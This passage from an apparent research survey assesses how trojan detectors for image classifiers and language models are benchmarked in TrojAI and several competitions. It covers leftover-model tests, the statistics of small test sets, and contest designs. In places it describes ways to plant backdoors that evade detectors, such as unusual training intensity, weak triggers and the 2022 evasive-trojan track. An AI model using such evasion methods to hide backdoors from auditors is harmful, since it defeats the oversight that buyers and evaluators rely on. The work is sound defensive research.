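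A detector could depend less on the training recipe by comparing parts of a single model with each other. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) introduced the San Diego method described earlier, which checks whether one class's final-layer weights stand out from the other classes'. Longer training would probably affect all classes to a similar degree, so it should not produce a single outlier.

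This method relies on a trigger that sends every input to the target class, but many TrojAI triggers affect only one source class. The natural variation between classes also depends on the architecture and dataset, so Reese and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on a large collection of labelled models. The detector could then depend on the evaluator's recipe again, though only through that one threshold.

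### A buyer who knows the base model

A real buyer, like a benchmark participant, may be able to subtract the public model. TrojAI considered the threat of an attacker who downloads a model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, fine-tunes it to add a trojan, and uploads it again under a similar name. The buyer can download the original too. Developers often say which public model they started from, and a buyer could check the claim by measuring how close the two models' weights are.

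This is a good reply to the objection that fine-tuned test models are unrealistically easy. Subtracting the public model's weights comes close to comparing a model with a known good copy, which the U.S. Army Research Office's call for proposals ruled out. But the public model is not a clean version of the model under test, because it is only a starting point and has not learned the new task.

A buyer that knows the base model still needs labelled clean and trojaned copies of it, fine-tuned for a similar task, to train the classifier. Clean fine-tuning changes the weights too, so the classifier has to learn which changes indicate a trojan. The buyer could make these copies itself. Training one of the simpler TrojAI models took 5 to 10 hours on an A100 graphics processor, so training 50 would take 250 to 500 hours. Fine-tuning might be quicker, but the buyer would still be inserting the trojans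 with its own method rather than the attacker's.

Subtraction also assumes that the public model is clean. If that model already contained a trojan that survived fine-tuning, subtraction would remove most of the evidence.

Weight analysis does not find the trigger, so one of the TrojAI teams that used it suggests screening large numbers of models this way and then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones. The second step would help with false alarms caused by unfamiliar training, but not with trojaned models that the weight classifier had passed as clean. The same team warns that attackers could deliberately adjust a trojaned model's weights so that it passes.

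### Fewer reference models and larger networks

The researchers estimate that the linear method generally needs about 50 reference models per architecture. The January 2022 language round had 210 reference models across nine combinations of task and architecture. That left about 23 for each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly.

Twenty-three reference models are so few that many weights can separate the trojaned ones from the clean ones by chance. Suppose that 12 of the 23 have trojans and that each model has 100 million weights, none of them related to the trojan. The chance that a given weight is higher in every trojaned model than in every clean one, or lower in every one, is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose 12 models from 23, or about one in 676,000. About 150 of the 100 million weights would separate the models perfectly, and the program would select them first.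 With 40 models, half of them trojaned, the expected number is only 0.0015. Many unrelated weights would still appear useful, but weights that are related to the trojan would have a better chance of ranking above them.

To find out how much of the problem came from the shortage of models, the researchers added the round's published test models to the training set, which at least tripled its size, and tested on the holdout models. Every classifier then had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77. That average is still well below the 0.97 that the method reached with 40 models per architecture in the question-answering round of August 2023, so the number of models clearly isn't all that matters.

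The sorted version of the method needed only 20 models to reach a ROC-AUC above 0.95 on small networks that the researchers trained from scratch to recognise pictures of clothing.

Larger networks should be harder to classify because they have more weights that can match the labels by chance, and more spare capacity, so a trojan can be spread over many tiny changes. Reese and colleagues report that the International Computer Science Institute's pipeline became less accurate as networks grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. The linear method's results on question answering in the January 2022 round fit this pattern, since it did better on DistilBERT and Electra than on the more complex RoBERTa.

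Comparisons between different architectures are less clear. In the image round of September 2022, the institute's detectors were right on 77% of the models that used MobileNet, a compact network designed for phones, 88% of the larger ResNet-50 models and 83% of the vision transformers. The linear classifier also did slightly worse on MobileNet than on the other two. Reese and colleagues caution that some architectures may show traces of a trojan more clearly than others, whatever their size.

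Large language models present both difficulties at once. The October 2024 round had 11 reference models, and no detector of any kind reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6.

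## Altered test sets: what happens when the hidden models are made differently

When a detector does well in one TrojAI round and badly in another, the reason is hard to identify because rounds usually differ in triggers, training settings and much else. An evaluator can learn more by keeping the detector fixed and changing one property of the hidden models, such as how reliably the trigger works. TrojAI's evaluators could do some of this with little new training, because they had tens of thousands of trained models that no round had used.

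### Entry criteria and leftover models

A trojaned model had to reach minimum scores to enter a round. In the question-answering round of August 2023, it needed an F1 score above 0.75 both on ordinary questions and on questions containing the trigger. F1 here measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the expected answer, which for a triggered question is the one the attacker wants. In the language-model round of April 2024, a model had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 0.25, and each of its triggers had to work more than 95% of the time.

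There are good reasons for such rules. If a trigger hardly ever works, it is unclear whether a detector that calls the model clean is wrong. Buyers would also reject a model that is bad at its ordinary task. But the rules limit which trojans a hidden set can test. A detector could get a perfect score in the April 2024 round and still miss every trojan that works 80% of the time, because the round contained none.

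An attacker might accept a weaker trojan. If a trigger works 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can try ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Reese and colleagues point out that a weak trojan may be enough when many people use the model or when the trigger often appears in its inputs. A weak trojan also needs fewer poisoned training examples, so it may leave fainter traces.

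The evaluators trained 28,235 models that no round used, about three in five of the total. According to NIST, these include models that missed the criterion for attack success. The evaluators therefore had a second hidden population without having to train more models.

### Weaker trojans

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, who helped evaluate TrojAI, used these leftover models to test how well detectors find weak trojans. For the question-answering round, they kept the rule for ordinary questions but reversed the rule for triggered ones, so every trojaned model in the new set had an F1 below 0.75 on triggered questions. Most scored between about 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. They ran every submission up to March 2024 on these models and measured how well each one distinguished them from the clean models in the original test set.

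The detectors did almost as well on the altered models as on the official ones, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. The size of a detector's fall had little relation to its score on the official models. Reese and colleagues conclude that the detectors had not overfitted to strong trojans in this round.

This is encouraging, but it is unclear what the detectors were responding to. NIST did not make these trojans weak on purpose. The leftover models had presumably gone through the usual poisoned training but only partly learned the trigger. A detector that recognises the effects of such training on the weights could still flag them, even if it would miss a weak trojan an attacker had made another way. Weight analysis did work well in this round. The new set also contained slightly more models that did relatively poorly on ordinary questions, which may have given detectors another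 clue.

Detectors for large language models did much worse. The researchers selected 12 models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time, from 40 leftover models from the April 2024 round that had kept a good MMLU score. These detectors take a long time to run, so the researchers tested only each team's best submission as of July 2024. Four of these had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the official test set. On the weaker trojans, their scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance.

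These scores are imprecise because they come from only 12 official test models and 12 with weaker triggers. The researchers had also picked each team's best submission by its official score, so the perfect scores probably included some luck, and the drop may overstate the effect of weaker triggers. Still, a buyer has little reason to trust a detector that ranks every official model correctly but does no better than chance on the models with weaker triggers.

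Trigger strength alone doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two rounds. The question-answering trojans were far below the entry threshold, yet detectors found most of them. The language-model trojans only had to fall short of 95%, so some may have worked most of the time.

### Which settings make a model hard to judge

NIST recorded the settings of every model it trained, so the evaluators could also look for patterns in the models that detectors got wrong. For the February 2021 image round, they used the 14 submissions with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and a ROC-AUC above 0.85. Ten came from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers and four from TrinitySRITrojAI. The evaluators dropped settings that were irrelevant or closely tied to others, which reduced the number from 60 to about 30.

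For each detector, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a model's settings that ends in a prediction of whether the detector will judge the model correctly. They then used Shapley values to measure how much each setting affects the prediction. Let *F* be the set of all settings, and let *v*(*S*) be the tree's average prediction for someone who knows only the settings in *S*. For a given model, the Shapley value of setting *i* is

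$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The Shapley value of setting *i* is the average change in the prediction from learning that setting, over every order of learning the settings. Suppose a tree predicts that a detector is right on 85% of models overall. Learning only that a model has a single trigger lowers the prediction to 80%, learning only that it trained for few epochs lowers it to 83%, and learning both lowers it to 70%. The single trigger lowers the prediction by 5 points if learned first and 13 if learned second, so its Shapley value is −9 points. The low number of epochs accounts for the remaining 6 points of the 15-point drop.

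The evaluators averaged the absolute values over the models, so their figures show how much a setting matters but not in which direction.

| Setting, February 2021 | Average shift in detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Which hidden set the model belonged to | 0.2 points |
| Architecture | 0.5 |
| Source of the background images | 0.9 |
| Probability of added fog | 2.4 |
| Probability of added rain | 3.7 |
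| Accuracy on triggered validation images | 3.9 (Perspecta-PurdueRutgers), 1.7 (TrinitySRITrojAI) |
| Accuracy on triggered test images | 1.8 (Perspecta-PurdueRutgers), 7.8 (TrinitySRITrojAI) |
| Number of training epochs | 4.7 (Perspecta-PurdueRutgers), 4.1 (TrinitySRITrojAI) |
| Number of classes | 5.4 |
| One trigger or two | 8.1 (Perspecta-PurdueRutgers) |
| Share of training data with the trigger | 8.4 |

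The low figure in the top row fits the earlier finding that detectors did about equally well on this round's test and holdout models. The settings that mattered most concern the trigger and how the model learned it.

The directions of these effects are less clear than their sizes. Models with one trigger were harder than models with two, at least for Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, and models trained for fewer epochs were harder for both teams. The share of training data with the trigger had the largest effect, but Reese and colleagues contradict themselves about its direction. They describe larger shares as harder to detect in their discussion, but list smaller ones in their conclusion. The number of classes affected the two teams in opposite ways.

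Some correlations also reversed between rounds. Longer training went with fewer mistakes in February 2021 but more in August 2022. Models with lower accuracy were harder to judge in February 2021, but those with higher accuracy were harder in September 2022. A buyer therefore can't use these findings as a simple list of warning signs.

### How far to trust the sensitivity analysis

Reese and colleagues' main concern is sparse coverage. The February 2021 settings allow about 900 million different models, and the evaluators had about 300. A sample can give a useful average without covering most of the possibilities, but 300 models are too few to show much about how settings combine. Even eight settings with two values each have 256 combinations, which leaves roughly one model for each.

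The evaluators could choose how many triggers to plant, but they did not control the number of epochs or the final accuracy, which depended on how training went. Both may be symptoms of something else that makes a model hard to judge.

The trees' average F1 score of 95% is weaker support than it sounds. F1 combines the share of a tree's positive predictions that were right with the share of positive cases it found. If a correct verdict by the detector counts as positive, and the detector is right 90% of the time, a tree that ignored the settings and always predicted a correct verdict would also score 95%. The trees also did not reproduce findings from an earlier analysis based on eigenvectors.

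The published margins of error are too narrow as well. In the August 2022 object-detection round, where detectors did much better on models trained for fewer than four epochs, the margins are about one point. They are calculated by counting every pairing of a detector and a model as a separate observation, which gives about 10,000 observations from only 144 models, even though different detectors often fail on the same models. If the detectors shared all their mistakes, the margins would be about 6 points for the briefly trained models and 10 for the rest. With these wider margins, the 19-point effect of training for fewer epochs would still be distinguishable from chance, but the apparent effect of a low learning rate would not, because only 16 models had one.

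Despite these problems, the analysis found some weaknesses that are hard to see in an average score. In the January 2022 language round, 25 fairly successful detectors were right on only 32% of the models with one kind of phrase trigger in named-entity recognition, the task of labelling names in text, and on 86% of all other models. Only about 17 of the 420 test models had this kind of trigger, so the weakness lowered the detectors' overall accuracy by about 2 points, but an attacker who knew of it could use that trigger every time.

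The evaluators tried to run older image detectors on the models from September 2022, whose settings they had balanced better. The old detectors could not load the new models because of upgrades to PyTorch, the software library they relied on. A container preserves a detector's software, but that software may be unable to open later models.

### Training the trojan harder or more gently

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted the same trojans with three levels of what they call training intensity. They varied the training settings because, they argue, benchmark makers choose ones that plant a trojan quickly and reliably, while an attacker trains a model only once and cares more about avoiding detection.

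| Training | Poisoned share of data | Learning rate | When training stopped | Average attack success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | trigger works 70% of the time | 75–98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | after 200 epochs | 75–100% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | trigger works 70% of the time | 74–91% |

Most of these values are close to TrojAI's. In its January 2022 language round, learning rates ranged from 1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>−5</sup> and poisoned shares from 1% to 10%. Aggressive training uses a learning rate slightly above that range, and conservative training uses half the minimum learning rate and half the minimum poisoned share. The exception is the length of aggressive training, since hardly any of that round's test models trained for even 26 epochs.

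The experiment used one language model, RoBERTa-base, and the two tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews and recognising hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. All the trojaned models did their normal task about equally well, with average accuracies between 91% and 95%.

The researchers tested three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS are trigger-inversion programs for language models. The Meta Classifier, taken from the winning entry in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, is a weight classifier that computes five statistics for each layer and passes them to a random forest. The researchers trained it on 100 models made with TrojAI's usual settings. On the sentiment models of TrojAI's January 2022 round, PICCOLO detected 81% of the trojaned models and correctly passed 96% of the clean ones. DBS detected 69% and passed 83%, and the Meta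 Classifier detected 69% and passed 100%.

Yan and colleagues tested 18 combinations of two tasks, three triggers and three detectors. They report that both aggressive and conservative training made trojans harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of them. In the most extreme case, the Meta Classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. The count of 12 may understate the problem, because PICCOLO already detected almost none of the moderately trained film-review models and its detection rate could hardly fall further.

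Aggressive training did more damage to DBS and the Meta Classifier, for different reasons. It moves the weights much further from those of a clean model, so their statistics no longer resemble the examples the Meta Classifier was trained on. It also ties the attacker's answer so closely to the exact trigger that similar phrases have no effect. The gradients that guide DBS's search then give no indication that it is near the right phrase.

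Conservative training did more damage to PICCOLO. This training leaves useful gradients around the trigger but stops before the model responds to the trigger with much confidence, so even a search that finds the right phrase may reject it as too weak. For a sentence trigger, Yan and colleagues report a loss of about 5.0 at the true trigger, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with a trigger that works at least 74% of the time. In a two-class task, each success has a loss below 0.7, so the failures would need an average loss of at least 17, which would require the model to be almost certain of the other answer. The explanation seems plausible, but the size of the difference may be wrong.

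For every combination of task and trigger, the conservative models' average attack success was below the 95% that the April 2024 round required. A round with that rule would exclude most of these models, so its leaderboard would not show that detectors miss them. Aggressive training produced triggers that worked every time in five of the six combinations. An evaluator could include these models by changing the training settings and keeping the same rules for attack success.

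Yan and colleagues suggest building detectors with models trained at several intensities. This would probably help a weight classifier, though an attacker could still choose an intensity outside the new range. Their study is small, and its main results cover only trojaned models, so they don't show how many false alarms the detectors would raise on clean models trained just as gently or aggressively.

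### Clean models that look trojaned

Reese and colleagues call a trigger-like weakness in a clean model a natural trojan or natural vulnerability. Evaluators at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory looked for signs of such weaknesses in the first 12 rounds. They took each team's best detector and identified the clean models that at least half of these detectors got wrong. They found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or 7%. The share was 4% to 14% in most rounds, but only 1 model in 108 in September 2022.

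Some of this agreement may be coincidence. If six detectors each independently flag 10% of clean models by mistake, at least three will flag the same clean model in 1.6% of cases. If each wrongly flags 20%, the figure rises to 10%. The evaluators appear to have included detectors with a cross-entropy as high as 0.65, barely better than answering 0.5 for every model, so some false-alarm rates may well have been that high.

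A few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. The March 2021 sentiment round had more suspicious clean models than any other round, 36 out of 252. But in the sensitivity analysis, Reese and colleagues leave that round out, partly because some of its supposedly clean models contained poison. The 14% for that round can't be treated as a false alarm rate until someone has checked the labels of those 36 models.

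The laboratory compared the settings of the suspicious models with those of random groups of clean models. In February 2021, the only setting that stood out was the strength of adversarial training, which was usually the highest available. This could be chance, since there were only six suspicious models and many settings to compare, but the same pattern appeared in March 2021. Reese and colleagues describe it as a general trend with exceptions. If the trend is real, training that protects a model against altered inputs also makes a detector more likely to flag it as trojaned.

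Accidental patterns in the training data can create natural vulnerabilities too. The laboratory trained a classifier on satellite images and found that the classifier's error rate for military facilities was markedly different in pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The researchers did not determine whether such vulnerabilities cause false alarms in trojan detectors.

Researchers tested directly whether clean models have patches that work like triggers. They searched the September 2022 image models for patches that would make each model misread traffic signs, running the search five times per model. Large patches fooled both clean and trojaned models. The most relevant patches were small, covering 5–15% of the sign, about the size of the planted polygons.

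In trojaned models, some of these small patches worked more than 80% of the time. When the original sign belonged to a class with a planted trigger, 73% of such patches produced the same wrong answer as that trigger, so the search had in effect rediscovered the trojan. After the researchers removed those patches, clean and trojaned models looked much the same, and apparently no small patch worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

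Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not seem to interfere with the programme's scores. That may be true of September 2022, but that round is a poor test because only one of its clean models had misled half of the detectors. It would be better to run the same experiment on the object-detection models of August 2022, where 8 of 72 clean models had misled half of the detectors.

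The separation between natural patches and planted triggers also depends on the entry criteria. NIST built its triggers to work nearly every time, so a trigger-inversion program can treat a patch that works 99% of the time as planted and one that works 60% of the time as natural. If an attacker accepted a trigger that worked 60% of the time, the program could detect the trojan only by lowering its threshold, which would also flag clean models with strong natural patches. An evaluator could measure this trade-off by putting leftover models with weak triggers and clean models with strong natural patches in the same hidden set.

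## Competitions: what each design keeps secret

TrojAI kept its test models secret, so NIST had to run every detector itself. Some other organisers released the test models and withheld only the labels, while others told teams that a model was trojaned and withheld some of its triggers. These contests are cheaper to run, but teams can learn more from what they receive.

### Hidden labels: the 2022 challenge

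In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, teams received 1,000 labelled image classifiers for building detectors. They also received 1,000 validation networks and 1,000 test networks, both without labels. Half of each set had trojans. Teams ran their detectors on their own computers and uploaded their predictions.

The validation set served the same purpose as TrojAI's test models, because teams could see their scores on it for three months and adjust their detectors. At five submissions a day, a participant could have made about 450. With that many submissions, the coin-toss attack described earlier would reach about 70% accuracy on 1,000 networks. Teams actually made far fewer submissions. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,210 from 70 teams across all tracks, or about 17 per team.

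The test set worked like TrojAI's holdout models. In *Test phase has started*, an organiser posting as mmazeika (2022) told teams that they could each submit five times, that scores would stay private, and that the best would count. Counting the best of five lets luck raise a team's score slightly. For five unrelated detectors that are each right 90% of the time, measured accuracy would rise by about one percentage point on 1,000 networks.

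Besides detecting trojans, teams could compete at identifying the class that a trojan makes a model predict, or at locating the trigger patch. The measure for locating the patch is overlap, which is the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover together.

| Task | Measure | Winner | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting trojans | ROC-AUC | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
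| Naming the target class | accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locating the patch | overlap | 28.4% | 6.6% |

Mazeika and colleagues report only test scores, so the gap between validation and test can't be calculated directly, but any drop must have been tiny for the best detectors. ROC-AUC cannot exceed 1, so the winner lost at most 0.0002 from validation to test, and the third-placed team, which scored 0.995 on the test, lost at most 0.005. The winner at naming the target class lost at most 1.4 points. The scores for locating the patch are low enough that the drop there could have been large.

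### What teams could learn from unlabelled networks

The rules of the CodaLab contest let teams use statistics of the whole validation or test set. A team could cluster the unlabelled networks, or train its detector on the detector's own most confident predictions. TrojAI's server prevented this by calling the detector separately for each model.

The rules also banned exploiting loopholes, meaning differences between clean and trojaned networks that the organisers had overlooked and could easily have removed. One example was the count, stored in some types of network layer, of data batches processed during training. The organisers made their trojaned networks by fine-tuning clean ones, so this count could have revealed which networks were trojaned.

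However, the rules allowed any feature derived from the trained weights, so a detector could use signs of the extra training. The winning team, Exness, trained simple regression models on summary statistics of each layer's weights. The Meta Classifier that Yan and colleagues found to be very sensitive to training settings came from this entry. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* found that linear classifiers can also separate many of these networks. Most winning entries in 2022 also used different methods for different image collections and architectures, which was possible because teams knew exactly which ones the test set would contain.

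Releasing the networks allowed a test set about twice the size of TrojAI's largest, and teams did not have to package their code for someone else's server. However, the organisers could no longer control how teams reached their answers, which was why NIST had refused take-home tests. The organisers banned training additional networks to stop richer teams from gaining an advantage, but they had to rely on teams' honesty and a manual check of the winners' code.

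The simpler format did not obviously attract more teams. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) lists up to 31 teams for TrojAI and up to 18 for the 2022 detection track, which was part of a contest with a $50,000 prize pool. The paper's own contest, part of a European Space Agency series, drew 217 teams on Kaggle in 2025 with prizes totalling $1,000. Building a container was therefore probably not the only thing that kept researchers away from TrojAI, although a four-year programme also has more time to attract teams than a three-month contest.

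### Trojans built to be hard to detect

In another track of the 2022 challenge, entrants acted as attackers. Each submitted 200 trojaned classifiers of handwritten digits, using triggers and target classes that the organisers had assigned. The triggers had to work at least 97% of the time on average. The contest server then ran three existing detectors to distinguish these networks from clean ones. An entrant's score was the highest ROC-AUC among the three detectors, and the entrant with the lowest score won.

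Ordinary trojans scored 0.941 and the organisers' own evasive trojans 0.739. The top three entries scored 0.493, 0.526 and 0.542, so even the best of the three detectors did little better than guessing. The scoring was flawed because it rewarded entrants for pushing a detector below 0.5. A detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.3 is still useful, because reversing its answers gives 0.7. Mazeika and colleagues say that the winning entries still beat the organisers' own trojans after allowing for this.

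The organisers had planned to build a new hidden set with the winning method, but they used the second-placed team's method instead and trained 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them trojaned. Teams received no labelled examples and were supposed to apply their existing detection methods without modification. This final round was open on CodaLab for three days and allowed five submissions. The three standard detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60, but two teams reached 1.000 and Exness reached 0.997.

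This final round came closest of all the contests to measuring the round-to-round gap. An outside team had designed the trojans, and the detectors' developers had no labelled examples of them. Even so, Exness scored only about 0.003 lower than in the main round. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan that evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new detector to find, which seems right.

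The result is weaker evidence that detectors can handle unfamiliar models in general. The digit images and both kinds of trigger had already appeared in the main round. Teams also had all 1,000 networks at once. If the rule on whole-set statistics still applied, a team could look for a property that split the networks into two equal groups, and then only need to work out which group had the trojans. Teams also ran their own code, so the organisers could not directly enforce the ban on modifying it.

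### Hidden triggers: the 2023 challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge (2023) moved to language models, and teams now had to find a model's triggers instead of deciding whether it was trojaned. Teams received a model with 1,000 trojans, each consisting of a trigger text and a target text that the model had learned to produce in response. There were 100 targets with ten triggers each. The organisers disclosed all the targets but the triggers for only 20 of them, and teams had to recover the other 800 triggers. One track used a model with 1.4 billion parameters and another a model with 6.9 billion.

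From July to November, teams worked on a development model and could submit five times a day. They then had about a week to work on a new test model, with five submissions in total. CodaLab (2023) set the same submission limits for the smaller model. The organisers used two measures:

- **Recall** measures how closely the predicted triggers match the wording of the planted ones.
- **Reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR)** measures how well the predicted triggers make the model produce the target, whether or not they resemble the planted ones.

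Entries were ranked by the average of REASR, which measures how often the submitted triggers work, and recall, which measures how closely they match the planted ones. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports a REASR of 0.987 and a recall of 0.167 for the winning entry. Random sentences from text similar to the disclosed triggers have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because some of their words match by accident. The winning team had found texts that nearly always worked, but there is no sign that it had found the planted triggers.

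The organisers compared the submitted triggers with their list of the planted ones, and so could see that the problem was not close to solved. It would have looked almost solved if they had checked only whether the submitted triggers worked.

### From the development model to the test model

The ability to find working triggers carried over well to the test models. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, report REASRs of 97% and 98% on the final leaderboards. Their team won the track for the smaller model and came second in the other. The triggers worked every time on the team's own machines, and the researchers attribute the difference to low-precision arithmetic, which gives slightly different results when the batch size changes.

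No team's recall on the test models exceeded 17%, which was no better than chance. Neither Maloyan and colleagues nor Straznickas and colleagues report the same methods' scores on the development models, so the exact change between the two sets of models is unknown.

The test models were harder, probably because the organisers had trained them further to resist this kind of search. Straznickas and colleagues started searches at planted triggers and checked whether small edits would make the target more likely. The search found no improvement nearby for 5.5% of the planted triggers tested in the smaller development model, compared with about 33% in the test model. The high REASR on this harder model is good evidence that the search did not depend on peculiarities of the development model.

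While studying the test model, the team discovered that a search for one target ran much faster if it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target. Some searches then needed only one to three steps. The team used this discovery in its entry, so its result does not show that a finished program would have worked unaided. In a TrojAI round, the team could not have studied the hidden models and could have made such a discovery only on a reference model.

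The rules allowed teams two days of computation on one A100 graphics processor. A full entry needed 20 predictions for each of the 80 targets, or 1,600 in total. Straznickas and colleagues cut the average search time from 120 seconds to 17 by tuning the search settings. This reduced the time that 1,600 searches would take from 53 hours, which exceeds the limit, to less than eight. The organisers could not time the searches because teams uploaded only the resulting text.

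Differences between development and test scores would also have been hard to interpret. The number of submissions fell when the model changed, and, as Mazeika (2023) announced in *TDC 2023 Update*, the test leaderboards became public only after the contest. A drop in score could have meant that a team had fitted its method to the development leaderboard or that the method did not suit the new model.

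The contest was also much easier than a buyer's task in some ways, because teams had the list of harmful outputs, 200 example triggers and the original model from before the trojans were inserted. Straznickas and colleagues point out that a real defender would probably lack all three. However, they expect that detecting whether a model has been corrupted is much easier than recovering the exact trigger. The contest could not test this because it had no clean models to classify.

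### Sixteen trojans in one network: SaTML 2024

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) that tested interpretability tools, which are meant to help people understand what a network has learned. All the entrants studied the same image classifier, which had 16 trojans. The organisers disclosed 12 of them, whose triggers were patches, visual styles such as a jaguar-skin texture, or ordinary objects such as forks.

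For the 12 disclosed trojans, entrants produced pictures or captions to help crowdworkers choose the right trigger from eight options. With the best earlier method, crowdworkers had chosen correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and one entry beat the 49% rate.

The other task was to identify four secret triggers by any means. Entrants knew that the triggers were ordinary objects, and apparently also knew the target classes. Five entries made 20 guesses in total, and 15 were right.

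| Secret trigger | Target class | Attack success rate | Entries that found it, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 |

All four trojans were far too weak to qualify for most TrojAI rounds, yet four of the five entries found the weakest one. This shows that people with good tools can find weak trojans when they know where to look. It is weaker evidence about an automatic detector that must decide whether a network has a trojan.

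Several wrong guesses resembled the target class. Two entries guessed "barrel" and "basket" for the drum trojan, and one guessed "boxing gloves" for the punching bag. The tools had probably recovered the normal appearance of the class or objects often seen with it, which is common in trigger inversion.

Two entries identified all four secret triggers, and both compared the trojaned network with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, ranks everyday concepts by how much more they affect the trojaned network than a clean network trained on the same images, but it finished third in the contest, according to *TextCAVs* (2024). Five entries are too few to show that the comparison explains these results, but TrojAI's call for proposals ruled out the advantage of comparing with a clean network.

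The secret triggers were not representative of all 16 either, because none of them was a style trigger. Casper and colleagues report that people could now rediscover every patch and object trigger with the help of at least one tool, but that style triggers remained very hard to rediscover.

### Why one network is not enough

The secret triggers show that a tool can find trojans its developer was not told about. They can't show how well it would do on another network, because all 16 trojans share one architecture and one training history. Adding more trojans to the same network would not help much. Suppose an evaluator tests a tool on *m* networks with *t* hidden trojans each. If σ<sub>b</sub> is the standard deviation of the tool's true success rate between networks, and σ<sub>w</sub> is the typical standard deviation of a single result within a network, the standard error of the average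 score is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mt}}$$

Increasing *t* shrinks only the second term. If a tool finds 75% of trojans on average, but this rate varies between networks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard errors are as follows:

| Hidden trojans | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 4 in one network | 28 points |
| 800 in one network | 20 points |
| 1 in each of 45 networks | 6 points |

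The 800 hidden triggers of the 2023 challenge give a precise score for one model but little information about others. A team can't estimate the variation between models from a single model, so it would not know how large its error was. Straznickas and colleagues found that a trigger for one target sped up the search for another, which is direct evidence that trojans in one model can be closely connected.

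The European Space Agency contest avoided this problem by putting a separate trigger in each of 45 models that forecast spacecraft telemetry. Teams had to reconstruct the shape of each trigger, knowing its length and that a poisoned model would repeat it in its forecast. But the organisers had fine-tuned all 45 models from a single clean model, which they also gave to the teams. The contest is therefore a better test of whether a method works across many trojaned copies of one model than of whether it works on models with different origins.

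### The designs side by side

In this comparison, "reference" means anything the organisers released with the answers. They released labelled models in TrojAI and the 2022 challenge, and known triggers in the 2023 challenge and at SaTML. For 2022, the validation set counts as the test models and the test set as the holdout models.

| Contest | What was hidden | Where the code ran | Submission limit | Compute limit | Gaps the design can reveal |
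|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | Whole models, with their labels and triggers | NIST's server | About one every 12 hours | Fixed hardware and a time limit | Reference-to-test and test-to-holdout; round-to-round if NIST reruns detectors on another round |
| 2022 challenge, main round | Labels of 2,000 networks | Teams' computers | 5 a day on validation, 5 in total on test | No time limit, but no training of extra networks | Reference-to-test and test-to-holdout |
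| 2022 challenge, final round | Labels of 1,000 networks with new trojans | Teams' computers | 5 in total | As in the main round | Round-to-round, for digit classifiers only |
| 2023 challenge | 800 of 1,000 triggers in each model | Teams' computers | 5 a day on the development model, 5 in total on the test model | Two days on one A100 | Reference-to-test within one model; the other two only mixed together |
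| SaTML 2024 | 4 of 16 triggers in one network | Entrants' computers | One guess per secret trigger | None | Reference-to-test within one network |

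## Language models: few test models and blind audits

TrojAI began work on large language models after Meta released Llama in February 2023, which gave researchers one of the first such models with downloadable weights. The evaluators could not afford to train models of this size from scratch, so they fine-tuned existing ones. Their first round with large language models, in April 2024, had only 12 reference models, 12 test models and no holdout models.

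Training costs only partly explain why the round was so small. Reese and colleagues report that NIST trained 209 models for the round but used only 24. Many of the others presumably did not meet the entry criteria. Scanning was also slow. A detector that used the full 30 minutes allowed per model would have needed more than four days to scan all 209. Larger models may also be harder to poison. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites research in which larger models needed more poisoned examples to learn a trojan reliably.

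The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge avoided much of this expense by putting 1,000 trojans into one model, but a result on one model is weak evidence about others. TrojAI used separate models, each with its own label, so its sample had to be very small.

### What a perfect score on 12 models means

By July 2024, four teams had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the April test models. If six of the 12 models have trojans, there are 924 possible choices for the six that a detector ranks highest, and only one is right. A random ranking is therefore perfect once in 924 tries. Over 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one perfect score is

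$$1-\left(\frac{923}{924}\right)^{100}\approx 0.10$$

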